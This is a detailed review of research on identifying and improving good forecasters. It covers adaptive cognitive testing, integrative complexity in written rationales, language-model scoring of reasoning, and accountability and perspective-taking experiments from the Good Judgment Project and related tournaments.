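All 20 scores took about 103 minutes to collect. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used data from the pilot and the main study to work out which tests were worth the time. They borrowed their method from exams such as the GRE and GMAT, in which a computer picks each question based on the candidate's performance so far.

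These exams rely on item response models. The simplest kind gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability in standard deviations above the average, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people of different ability. With a = 1 and b = 0, an average person (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of answering correctly, someone with θ = 1 has a 73% chance, and someone with θ = 2 has an 88% chance.

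Merkle and colleagues treat each whole test as a single question with a score between 0 and 1. They use the same kind of formula for a person's expected score, and add a number for how widely scores vary around it. A separate part of the model handles people who get the lowest or highest possible score. They first fit the model to a large group to estimate each test's properties, then hold these fixed and find the θ that makes a new person's scores most probable. If a person's result on one test suggests θ = 1 and their result on another suggests 0.4, the estimate will fall in between, closer to the value from the test that discriminates better.

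An information function shows how precisely a test measures people at each level of ability. For a simple right-or-wrong question, the information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is how sharply the question separates people of higher and lower ability. With a = 1, a question that someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units. A question they have a 95% chance of answering correctly provides only about 0.05, because a correct answer was nearly certain. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Four units therefore give a standard error of about 0.5, and nine give about 0.33.

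### The most informative tests

The pilot participants came from Facebook and answered 15 forecasting questions. The model's estimates of their ability correlated at 0.71 with their accuracy. A plain average of their standardized test scores correlated at 0.70, so the model is useful mainly for choosing tests.

The matrices, denominator neglect and Bayesian updating provided the most information. The matrices take about 11 minutes and Bayesian updating about six, but the CRT and denominator neglect take only two or three minutes each and provide the most information per minute. Leapfrog provided little information at any level of ability, as did two scores from a quiz that mixes general knowledge with unanswerable questions.

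| Tests | Time | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 scores | 103 minutes | 0.70 |
| CRT, denominator neglect (two versions), Berlin Numeracy Test, Shipley vocabulary, number series | 17 minutes | 0.61 |
| The same, with Shipley abstraction and matrices | 38 minutes | 0.67 |

The main study took place about eight months later. Merkle and colleagues scored its 1,194 participants using the test properties from the pilot, and the results correlated 0.99 with scores from a model they fitted to the new data. The correlation with forecasting accuracy was 0.67, or 45% of the variance. This is a fair out-of-sample result because the ability scores came only from the cognitive tests, so the researchers couldn't have tuned them to fit anyone's forecasts. But the possible confusion about how to enter the five values applies here too.

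In this analysis, a test is "informative" if it helps to estimate the single number that describes each person in the model. That number reflects what the 20 scores have in common, which is probably close to general intelligence. A test of a skill that matters only for forecasting would therefore appear nearly uninformative. One existing task, extending a series of data points, closely resembles the forecasting questions, yet it correlated at most 0.30 with any other score. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that their low-rated tests might measure aspects of forecasting that a single number cannot represent.

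Most of the tests provided more information about people below average than about people above it. For tests without a clear maximum score, the researchers used the highest score in the pilot as the maximum, so later participants who beat it would get no extra credit.

### Adapting the order to each person

In the adaptive version, everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. The computer then estimates the person's ability, picks the remaining test that would be most informative at that level, and repeats both steps. Merkle and colleagues simulated this process using the scores of the 146 people who had completed everything in the pilot, rather than trying it on new participants.

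The first test chosen was always a version of denominator neglect, which takes two or three minutes. It alone correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy, a higher correlation than any intelligence test achieved in the GJP or the HFC. Choosing tests by information per minute gave better results than choosing them by information alone when total testing time was between about 25 and 50 minutes. After an hour, further tests added almost nothing.

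The computer chose nearly the same order for everyone, so adapting the tests to the person brought little benefit. Merkle and colleagues suggest that organizers could use one fixed order, or three orders, one each for people of low, average and high ability. They would give the denominator neglect test and the CRT if 10 minutes were available, and six or seven tests if there were 20.

### Modeling the forecasting questions

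An item response model can also describe the forecasting questions. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, fitted one to the forecasts of the same 1,194 people. They divided each error by the historical standard deviation of the quantity being forecast, so that errors in rubles and percentages could be compared. If the dollar's value had a historical standard deviation of 10 rubles, a forecast that missed by 5 rubles had an error of 0.5.

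For each question, the model estimates a set of typical answers and how widely people's answers scatter around them. More able forecasters' answers scatter less: the scatter is divided by e^(aθ), where θ is the forecaster's ability and a is again the question's discrimination. With a = 1, the answers of someone one standard deviation above average in ability scatter 37% as much as an average person's, and the answers of someone one standard deviation below average scatter 2.7 times as much.

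The model also has a term for how much the outcome surprised people in general, so an unpredictable jump in the ruble doesn't count against everyone who failed to foresee it. But the model gives the highest possible ability estimate to a person whose answers all match the typical ones exactly, so someone who saw the jump coming would get a lower estimate than someone who didn't. Scoring people by how close their answers are to the crowd's has the same weakness.

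Setti and colleagues decided in advance to use the middle surveys to predict accuracy in the first and last ones. They report that the ability estimates predicted that accuracy well and were less uncertain than S-scores. They also found that difficult questions measure skilled forecasters better, so a harder version of the test might do more to separate elite forecasters from good ones. They warn that choosing forecasting questions by how informative they are is less straightforward than it is for an ordinary exam.

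## Integrative complexity in forecasters' written reasons

Neither the Good Judgment Project (GJP) nor the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) tested its forecasters for integrative complexity, but many forecasters wrote rationales, and researchers have since used computers to score tens of thousands of these for complexity. People who write more complex rationales tend to forecast better, with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.3. They also write longer rationales, and complexity scores rise with length, so further analysis is needed to tell whether complexity matters in itself.

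### Tetlock's experts

Much of the interest in complexity goes back to *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock's book on 284 political experts. Tetlock gave them the questionnaire that separated foxes from hedgehogs, and also had experts write down their thoughts about some of their forecasts. Coders scored these notes, called thought protocols, for whether an expert mentioned conflicting considerations and then tried to reconcile them.

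Tetlock measured accuracy by calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely probabilities match frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is how well a person's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't. If 30% of the governments on a list will fall within five years, an expert who gives each of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. One who gives 60% to those that fall and 10% to those that survive discriminates well but is badly calibrated.

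According to Collins's notes on the book, foxes did better than hedgehogs on both measures, while years of experience made no difference. Foxes also wrote more complex protocols. Tetlock ran a path analysis, a set of linked regressions like the GJP's model of updating, and traced the foxes' advantage to their more complex thoughts and more cautious probabilities.

Complex thinking could easily make forecasters more cautious. Someone who has written down a good argument against their view is less likely to claim 95% certainty, which improves calibration if most people are overconfident. But caution doesn't improve discrimination, so it can't explain why foxes did better on that too.

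According to *Finding the Foxes*, a student thesis from Leiden University, foxes forecast better the more they knew about a subject. Hedgehogs did not, and were at their worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields. Elaborative complexity could explain this, since a hedgehog who knows more can find more reasons for the same conclusion. (Expertise does help with some subjects. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analyzed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at everything.)

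Tetlock observed how his experts thought rather than assigning them a way of thinking, so his path analysis can't establish causation. Experts who took the task more seriously could have written fuller notes and also chosen their probabilities more carefully.

### Rationales from two tournaments

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, looked for the same relationship in tournaments. They expected better forecasters to write with more dialectical complexity (weighing competing perspectives) but not with more elaborative complexity (developing a single one). The correlations below are from their preprint. The published abstract repeats the claims about dialectical complexity and comparison classes but drops the claim that top forecasters write more about the past, so the preprint's minor results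 may have changed in revision.

Both studies used only the first rationale a person wrote on each question, because later ones often just update an earlier thought. They included only rationales of at least ten words and people who had written at least ten of them. Each rationale was scored with AutoIC, and the scores were averaged for each person.

The first study used a 2019 IARPA contest in which 537 paid Mechanical Turk workers answered 399 questions. Judging by the dates and numbers, they were largely the same workers as in the second season of the HFC. They didn't work in teams but could read each other's rationales. The final sample was 485 people and 27,507 rationales, which averaged 73 words. Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each forecast with IARPA's consensus forecast for the same question on the same day.

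The second study used 69,263 first rationales from all four years of the GJP. Its sample size of 1,948 is the number of forecaster-years, so a person who took part in three years counts three times.

| Average for each person | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 contest | Correlation with accuracy, GJP |
|---|---|---|
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | |
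| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Word count | 0.12 | |

Elaborative complexity and word count also correlated with accuracy in the GJP, but less strongly than the other complexity scores. In the 2019 contest, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the order of the highest three is uncertain. The researchers had predicted the gap between dialectical and elaborative complexity, but they tested each score only against word count, not against the other.

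The GJP correlations are probably too high for a typical forecaster because they mix very different groups. In the fourth year, superforecasters wrote an average of 83 words per rationale and had an average standardized accuracy of 0.39. Untrained people who worked alone wrote 28 words and had an accuracy of −0.07. Across such a mixture, complexity would correlate with accuracy even if it made no difference within any of the groups. The 2019 contest had no such groups, so I'd trust its lower figures more as a guide to ordinary forecasters. (The GJP's accuracy scores were also less noisy, but that would raise a correlation of 0.20 only to about 0.22.)

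The way Karvetski and colleagues filtered forecasts from the 2019 contest may have slightly favored complex writers. To remove forecasts made when the answer was already obvious, they dropped every forecast for which the consensus turned out to be almost exactly right, such as 95% or more on an event that happened. This removed about 31,000 of the 75,479 forecasts. But they kept forecasts for which the consensus was 95% and the event didn't happen. The sample therefore contains too many cases in which near-certainty was a mistake, which favors people who hedge.

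### Comparison classes

A comparison class is a set of similar past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. One question in the 2019 contest was whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium range or longer between June 20 and September 30. One forecaster took what psychologists call the inside view, writing that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another took the outside view, writing that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

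The second forecaster's observation can be turned into a probability. Between the last launch, in November 2017, and the day the question opened, about five periods as long as the one in the question had passed without a launch. A common rule of thumb adds one to the number of launches and two to the number of periods, which gives 1/7, or about 14%. The forecaster can then raise this estimate because North Korea had resumed testing shorter-range missiles that May.

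Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to recognize rationales that use a comparison class. For each of 100 questions, they picked one rationale that used a comparison class and one that didn't. Pairing rationales from the same question kept the program from treating topic words like "gold" or "price" as signs of good reasoning. It learned to rely on words such as "year", "last", "average" and "between", and gave each rationale a score from 0 to 1. One of the researchers rated 332 further rationales by hand, and these ratings correlated 0.52 with the program's scores. The two sets of scores share only about 27% of their variance, so the program is a fairly rough instrument.

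Even so, the program's scores predicted accuracy better than forecasters' own reports did. In the fourth year of the GJP, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores that year. The two measures correlated only 0.29. People may tick the box out of habit, or because they were trained to use comparison classes.

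### Complexity or length

Word count correlated above 0.70 with all three complexity scores and with the comparison class score in the 2019 contest. This is expected because AutoIC adds points for phrases it recognizes, and a longer text has room for more of them. Karvetski and colleagues give two rationales for the North Korea question as examples. In the first, which is about 65 words long and scored 1.5, the forecaster argues that North Korea isn't afraid to test missiles and will probably do it again. In the second, which is twice as long and scored 4, the forecaster weighs the country's wish for attention against the risk of trouble with China.

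The average scores are low. In a regression on the GJP rationales, the baseline score for an untrained person working alone is 1.42, and each word adds about 0.007 points. That person's 28-word rationale should therefore score about 1.6, and a superforecaster's 83-word rationale about 2.3. On the seven-point scale, 2 means one perspective with a hint that others exist, and only scores of 4 or more indicate connections between perspectives. These studies therefore mostly compare people who never qualify their view with people who sometimes do. They provide little evidence on whether integrating perspectives, the harder half of integrative complexity, makes forecasts better.

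Karvetski and colleagues checked whether complexity was just a stand-in for length by comparing each measure's correlation with accuracy to that of word count, using a test for correlations that come from the same people and share a variable. In both studies, integrative complexity, dialectical complexity and the comparison class score correlated with accuracy significantly more strongly than word count did, but elaborative complexity did not.

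The test doesn't tell us how much of the relationship is left between people who write equally long rationales. The published correlations allow a rough estimate. If dialectical complexity correlates 0.20 with accuracy, word count correlates 0.12 with accuracy, and the two correlate 0.70 with each other, the correlation between dialectical complexity and accuracy at a fixed length is

(0.20 − 0.12 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.12²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.16

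The same calculation gives 0.14 for comparison classes, 0.12 for integrative complexity, 0.04 for elaborative complexity, and about −0.03 for word count at a fixed level of dialectical complexity. So in the 2019 contest, length doesn't explain the link between dialectical complexity and accuracy, but it explains most of the link for elaborative complexity. This fits the idea that forecasters benefit from weighing opposing considerations ("however") but not from adding supporting ones ("moreover").

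Interest or intelligence could also explain the link between complexity and accuracy, since more interested or more intelligent people may write more balanced rationales and forecast better for other reasons. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that fluid intelligence may partly explain why superforecasters score high on dialectical complexity, but their analysis includes no intelligence scores.

### How training, teams and selection changed the language

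The GJP assigned training and teams at random, so Karvetski and colleagues could also test whether these conditions changed how people wrote. Each number in the table is the difference associated with one condition, holding the others constant. The complexity columns also control for word count.

| Condition | Standardized accuracy | Words per rationale | Integrative complexity | Dialectical complexity | Elaborative complexity |
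|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in probability | +0.09 | +16 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Working in a team | +0.18 | +9 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Being a superforecaster | +0.23 | +26 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Being judged on one's reasoning | +0.04 | +21 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

All four conditions were associated with more complex rationales, but the differences are tiny on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference for superforecasters, 0.11, is as much as AutoIC would add for about 16 more words. All four conditions also raised the comparison class score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For training, this could be a direct effect of the lessons, which told people to look for comparison classes.

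The table is also evidence that writing more doesn't in itself make people accurate. Forecasters whom the GJP judged on their reasoning wrote 21 more words but were only slightly more accurate, while team members wrote nine more words and improved over four times as much.

Random assignment makes it more plausible that training and teams caused these changes in language, but the analysis covers only people who wrote enough to qualify. In the first year, the GJP put about 200 people in each condition, and just 14 of the untrained people working alone met the criteria. Teams encouraged members to explain themselves, so less committed forecasters may have qualified more easily in teams. The GJP didn't choose superforecasters at random, so the differences in their language could also come from selection.

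Karvetski and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict a writer's group from the language of a rationale. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model, given one rationale from each group, correctly identifies which group each came from. Random guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Groups compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| People working alone, without and with training | 0.60 |
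| Trained people, alone and in teams | 0.65 |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.64 |
| Trained teams judged on their reasoning, and superforecasters | 0.62 |

The true figures are probably a little lower, since the researchers tested the model on the same rationales they had fitted it to. Some of the signals also have more to do with socializing than with reasoning. Informal words like "agree" and "haha", along with "I" and "my", helped to identify teams and superforecasters. A single rationale is a small sample of someone's thinking, so a low AUC is compatible with clearer differences in averages over many rationales, even though nobody could reliably identify a superforecaster from one.

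### Forecasters on a public website and financial analysts

A study that didn't use complexity scores also found the phrases that distinguish good forecasters. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, analyzed 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They ranked users by standardized Brier score and compared the best 500 with the worst 500.

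The best forecasters wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words against 47 (counting punctuation marks as words). They made more uncertain statements, used more numbers and less emotional language, and referred more to the past and less to the present and future. They also quoted outside sources more often. The phrases that most strongly indicated a good forecaster included "it seems unlikely", "based on the" and "However" at the start of a sentence. "It will be" and "will continue to" indicated a bad one.

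Zong and colleagues then trained several programs to tell the groups apart. The best one, built on Google's language model BERT, was right about 77% of the time for the top and bottom 200 users, and 65% of the time for the top and bottom 1,000, who made up nearly all users. Most users had made only about ten forecasts with explanations, so luck partly decided which group they were in, and no program could have predicted the effect of luck.

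They also tried to identify good forecasters from only the first explanation each person had written. Of the 100 people whom BERT rated highest, 67 were in the better half of forecasters. Of the 100 whose first forecasts were most accurate, 62 were in the better half, and that ranking can't be made until the questions close. The first explanation therefore predicted a person's skill about as well as the accuracy of the first forecast did, but neither predicted it very well.

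The study didn't separate word choice from length. Karvetski and colleagues tested some of the same patterns and found that tentative words correlated with accuracy in the 2019 contest but not in the GJP. The reverse was true of quotations and first-person pronouns. Different rules may explain this, since quoting a source gives the writer less of an advantage when everyone can read it.

Zong and colleagues also studied about 16,000 notes by financial analysts who had forecast companies' earnings. They compared each analyst's accurate forecasts with the same analyst's inaccurate ones and found the opposite result for uncertainty, with fewer uncertain statements in the more accurate notes. Better forecasters may feel sure less often but still be right more often when they do. Analysts who expressed more uncertainty than their peers had smaller errors (a correlation of 0.24), but with only 19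 analysts that could easily be due to chance.

A correlation between forecasters' average integrative complexity and their average accuracy doesn't imply that a person's more complex rationales accompany that person's more accurate forecasts.

### Scoring reasoning with a language model

The largest recent study covers both people and single forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate GJP rationales on 60 reasoning patterns, then combined the ratings into one score with a regression that drops weak predictors. They always tested the score on questions or people left out of the fitting. For comparison, they did the same with older measures: AutoIC's three scores, the comparison class program, word count and over a hundred categories of words.

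| Combined score | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older measures | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The correlation of 0.51 is much higher than any found for a complexity score, and complexity contributed little to it. Among the older measures, the comparison class score had the largest weight in predicting people's accuracy, at 0.048, compared with 0.004 for dialectical complexity. The regression dropped AutoIC's integrative and elaborative scores. It also dropped GPT-4o's rating of dialectical reasoning, both for people and for single forecasts.

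This weakens the case that dialectical complexity matters in its own right, but does not settle the question. When several predictors overlap, this type of regression tends to keep one and discard the rest, even if the discarded ones are nearly as good. The pattern with the largest negative weight for people, −0.036, was "simplification bias", or reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view, which is close to the opposite of integrative complexity. Perhaps oversimplifying is a clear sign of a poor forecaster, while further complexity adds little. The overall results are consistent with this. When the researchers sorted people into nine equal groups by their score, average accuracy rose by 0.24 from the lowest group to the third, but only by 0.08 from the seventh to the ninth.

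Other heavily weighted patterns were a good match between the rationale and the probability (0.046), attention to the time left (0.032) and agreement with a teammate (0.025). Agreement with a teammate mostly shows that the forecaster was in a team. The match between rationale and probability depends on the forecast as well as the text, because GPT-4o was given each person's probability. The older measures used only the text, which puts them at some disadvantage in the comparison.

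GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of the events of 2011 to 2015, which could have led it to give higher ratings to rationales that proved right. To test this, the researchers applied the same scoring, without refitting it, to rationales about 24 questions that closed in the summer of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, nearly as high as before, so hindsight can't explain most of the result.

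Rationale length, measured as the square root of the word count, correlated 0.24 with a person's accuracy but less than 0.01 with the accuracy of a single forecast. Single forecasts are noisier, which lowers their correlations, but noise can't fully explain the difference. If it had weakened the correlation for length as much as it weakened the one for GPT-4o's score, length would still have correlated about 0.09 with the accuracy of single forecasts. A likelier reason is that the measure of people's accuracy rewards updating, while the measure for single forecasts covers only first forecasts. People who write long rationales may be the committed forecasters who also return to revise their estimates.

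Readers nevertheless treat length as a sign of quality. In the last season of the GJP, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of other people's rationales from 1 to 5 without seeing the probabilities. Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating correlated 0.62 with the square root of the word count and only 0.07 with accuracy. The raters paid almost no attention to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the researchers' regression. In the 2025 data, helpfulness ratings had a higher correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts, 0.19, but still depended heavily on length.

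The researchers also compared 214 new GJP forecasters who had received probability training with 199 who hadn't. The trained group wrote more like superforecasters, with longer rationales (43 words against 29) that used more facts and statistical reasoning, even after adjusting for length. They also used more dialectical reasoning, but that difference was not significant after adjusting for length. Over three seasons, the two groups were almost equally accurate, with averages of −0.12 and −0.13. Training did improve accuracy in larger GJP samples, so this sample may have been too small or too unusual to show the benefit.

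## Experiments that change how people reason about a forecast

Forecasters who write more complex rationales tend to forecast better, but interest or intelligence could explain both. To test whether complex reasoning itself improves predictions, researchers have to change how people reason and then measure accuracy. They can't assign people a level of integrative complexity, so they have made people expect to justify their predictions, asked them to imagine many possible futures, or shown them opposing views. The results are mixed. In a well-known 1987 experiment, people who expected to justify themselves were more accurate and less overconfident. Two years later, the same kind of pressure led people to weaken good predictions by giving weight to irrelevant facts.

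### Having to justify a prediction

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test. Participants then predicted how the same people had answered 16 other items. One group knew their predictions would stay anonymous. Another learned, before seeing any answers, that they would have to justify their predictions. A third learned this only after seeing the answers.

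People who knew in advance formed more integratively complex impressions of the test-takers than the other two groups did. They also predicted the remaining answers more accurately, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The people who found out late had just as much reason to be careful about what they said, so caution in reporting can't explain the benefit, which seems to come from how people first take in the evidence.

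A test-taker might say that she loves parties and also that she prefers to work alone. Someone who settles on "outgoing" after the first answer will confidently predict a sociable response to every later item, while someone who tries to reconcile the two answers will expect a mixture and be less sure. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that greater complexity statistically accounted for the gains in both accuracy and confidence in the 1987 experiment.

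Tetlock and Kim's experiment is the most direct evidence that complex reasoning improves predictions, but it varied who had to justify their predictions, not how complex their reasoning was. People who expect to explain themselves probably also read more carefully and try harder, and that extra effort could produce both the more complex reasoning and the greater accuracy.

Similar experiments have had less success. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions and found that accountability improved their confidence judgments under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) expected that having to justify their judgments would help people on a task that requires weighing several pieces of information and hurt them on one that depends on remembering earlier cases. In both experiments, it changed neither their accuracy nor how they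 reached their judgments. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that only quite specialized forms of accountability make people more self-critical, and that most forms don't improve judgment.

### The dilution effect

Tetlock and Boettger suspected that complex reasoning would do harm when most of the available information is useless. They tested this with the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken a sound prediction.

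Suppose the average grade at a university is 3.0, and a student called Robert studies 31 hours a week, which justifies predicting 3.6 for him. You then learn that he plays tennis a few times a month, is cheerful, has a reputation for honesty and has never dated anyone for longer than two months. If none of this has anything to do with grades, the prediction should stay at 3.6. But someone who counts all five facts equally, and treats each irrelevant one as evidence that he is average, will predict (3.6 + 4 × 3.0)/5 = 3.12, which removes four-fifths of the predicted difference between Robert and the average student.

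In the experiment, 160 students read that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some learned nothing else, and others received irrelevant, supporting or contradicting facts. Half expected a taped interview about the information they had used, and the researchers promised the other half complete confidentiality. Everyone knew they could ignore the information and guess 3.0 if they found it useless. The table shows the average distance of their predictions from 3.0 and the complexity of their written impressions of Robert on the seven-point scale.

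| Facts about Robert | Distance from 3.0, confidential | Distance from 3.0, accountable | Complexity, confidential | Complexity, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Plus supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Plus contradicting facts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Irrelevant facts cut the distance between the confidential students' predictions and the average by almost half, and the accountable students' by more than 80%. The accountable students' predictions ended up 0.11 from the average, about what they would have predicted by counting all five facts equally. A second task, judging whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, produced the same pattern. On an 11-point scale, irrelevant facts reduced the distance from the midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45 among confidential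 students and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones.

Accountability made the students' predictions more extreme when they had supporting facts, and no more moderate when they knew only Robert's study hours. This suggests that accountable people weren't simply choosing safe answers in the middle of the scale. They used whatever information they had more thoroughly, good or bad. One accountable student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that playing sports meant he had a lot of energy, which would help his grades.

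Complexity explains part of this. Among students given irrelevant facts, those who wrote more complex impressions made more moderate predictions (a correlation of 0.46 in both tasks). Among those given supporting facts, they tended to make more extreme ones, though neither correlation (0.25 and 0.23) was significant on its own. In the grade task, accountability correlated with moderation at 0.36 when the facts were irrelevant, and at 0.21 after Tetlock and Boettger controlled for complexity. More than half of the correlation remained, so something besides measured complexity also contributed.

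Nobody could check the predictions, because Robert didn't exist. The claim that the students made a mistake rests on ratings from a separate group, at least 80% of whom judged each irrelevant fact useless for predicting grades. Tetlock and Boettger also concede that the students may have been reasonable to assume that an experimenter wouldn't give them facts for no reason. This excuse is weaker for tournament forecasters, because they choose most of their own reading, and journalists pick stories that are interesting rather than stories that help to answer a particular forecasting question.

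The basic effect has also become less certain. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, ran a preregistered repeat of the grade task with 796 people and didn't find the effect. Each figure in the table above averages only about 20 students, so the larger experiment is stronger evidence on whether irrelevant facts alone make grade predictions less extreme, though it didn't test what accountability adds. Other researchers have found dilution in various other tasks, but Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues, in *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, dispute the usual explanation that people combine the evidence badly.

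### Imagining too many futures

Some consultants try to cure overconfidence by having clients imagine a wide range of futures, each with a detailed story of how it could come about. Tetlock tried this on the political experts in his 2005 book, with questions about the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to a summary of the book on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. They also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

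Foxes who specialized in the topic made this mistake most often, although foxes had generally forecast better than hedgehogs. These foxes took the stories seriously and knew enough to fill in plausible details, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd stories without considering them.

An invented example shows how the inflation can arise and why rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't correct it. An expert is 80% sure that Canada will stay together. She then imagines several routes to a breakup, such as Quebec seceding while the Atlantic provinces stay with Ontario, or Alberta drifting toward the United States. Each seems 10% or 15% likely, and together they reach 60%. She still thinks 80% is about right for a united Canada, so her total is 140%. Dividing everything by 1.4 gives 57% for a united Canada and 43% for a breakup. If Canada stays together, her Brier score is 0.37 instead of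 the 0.08 she would have had without the exercise.

In terms of integrative complexity, the exercise encourages differentiation without integration. The experts thought of more possibilities but didn't work out how a higher probability for one should lower the others. That may be why the exercise backfired, but this is a guess, because Econlib's summary gives no complexity scores for it. The exercise also shows that people can be too open-minded, at least about unlikely possibilities.

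### Rewarding good reasoning or good results

The experiments described so far each lasted a single session or exercise. The Good Judgment Project (GJP) ran a much longer one in the last season of its tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. It gave 1,850 forecasters the same 90-minute training and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*). The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy, the process group only for the quality of its reasoning, and the hybrid group for both equally. Within each group, some people worked alone and others in teams. They chose from 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015.

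Half of the process score came from other forecasters, who rated how useful each rationale was and how well it applied the training. The other half came from behavior that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons: making more forecasts per question, including more links, clicking on more news stories and writing more comments.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The outcome group had a Brier score of 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330 (lower is better). The gap between individuals in the outcome and process groups was much smaller, at about 0.02, and individuals in the hybrid group were no less accurate than those in the outcome group. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group became more accurate than the process group as the season went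 on.

The process group wrote more convincing rationales. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. Overall, 85% of these changes were improvements, but changes prompted by the process group's rationales improved accuracy no more than those prompted by the outcome group's.

Given this result, the correlations from earlier seasons may not be causal. In every group, people who reported using the training guidelines more often were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to follow them had the worst scores. Good forecasters may use comparison classes and post links because they are trying to find the right answer, and awarding people points for the same habits doesn't necessarily give them that motive.

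Feedback is another likely explanation. The outcome group received new accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group could see how questions had turned out but got its Brier scores only after the season ended. Process forecasters also knew what their judges wanted, because they received examples of highly rated rationales every month. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted that people who know their audience's views will tend to conform to them, which takes little effort. People tend instead to criticize their own reasoning in advance when they are preparing for questions from someone whose opinions they don't know.

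The experiment provides little evidence on whether integrative complexity improves forecasting accuracy, because process accountability made rationales longer but hardly more complex.

Chang and colleagues also compared accountability with no accountability. The average forecast of people who received no feedback on their reasoning or results had a Brier score of 0.411, against 0.282 for people on the same platform who were held accountable for their results. The researchers concluded that accountability improves forecasts, but they acknowledge that the groups weren't well matched and that they hadn't assigned people to the control group at random. Feedback alone could also explain part of the gap.

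### Showing forecasters opposing views

A more direct way to encourage dialectical complexity is to give forecasters conflicting arguments. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare*, tested this with 518 members of the public in the first year of a three-year tournament. They forecast carbon dioxide levels, the US poverty rate and the number of armed conflicts that don't involve a state. They then read five rationales, which were presented as teammates' but adapted from experts' answers, and could revise their forecasts. Chen randomly assigned people to read either rationales that made similar points or rationales of the same length that made a wide range of points.

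The diverse rationales made no significant difference to accuracy.

| Average error, one-year forecasts | Similar rationales | Diverse rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| US poverty rate (percentage points) | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Armed conflicts | 4.41 | 4.15 |

People revised only about 7% of their forecasts after reading diverse rationales and 10% after reading similar ones. With so few revisions, even excellent arguments could hardly have changed the averages. The experiment therefore shows that people mostly ignored the opposing views, but not whether considering them would have helped. In four studies of pairs making numerical estimates, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011, *Two to Tango*) similarly found that people gave too little weight to their partner's estimate, especially when it was far from their own. Having to discuss the question and agree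 on a joint estimate made them more accurate.

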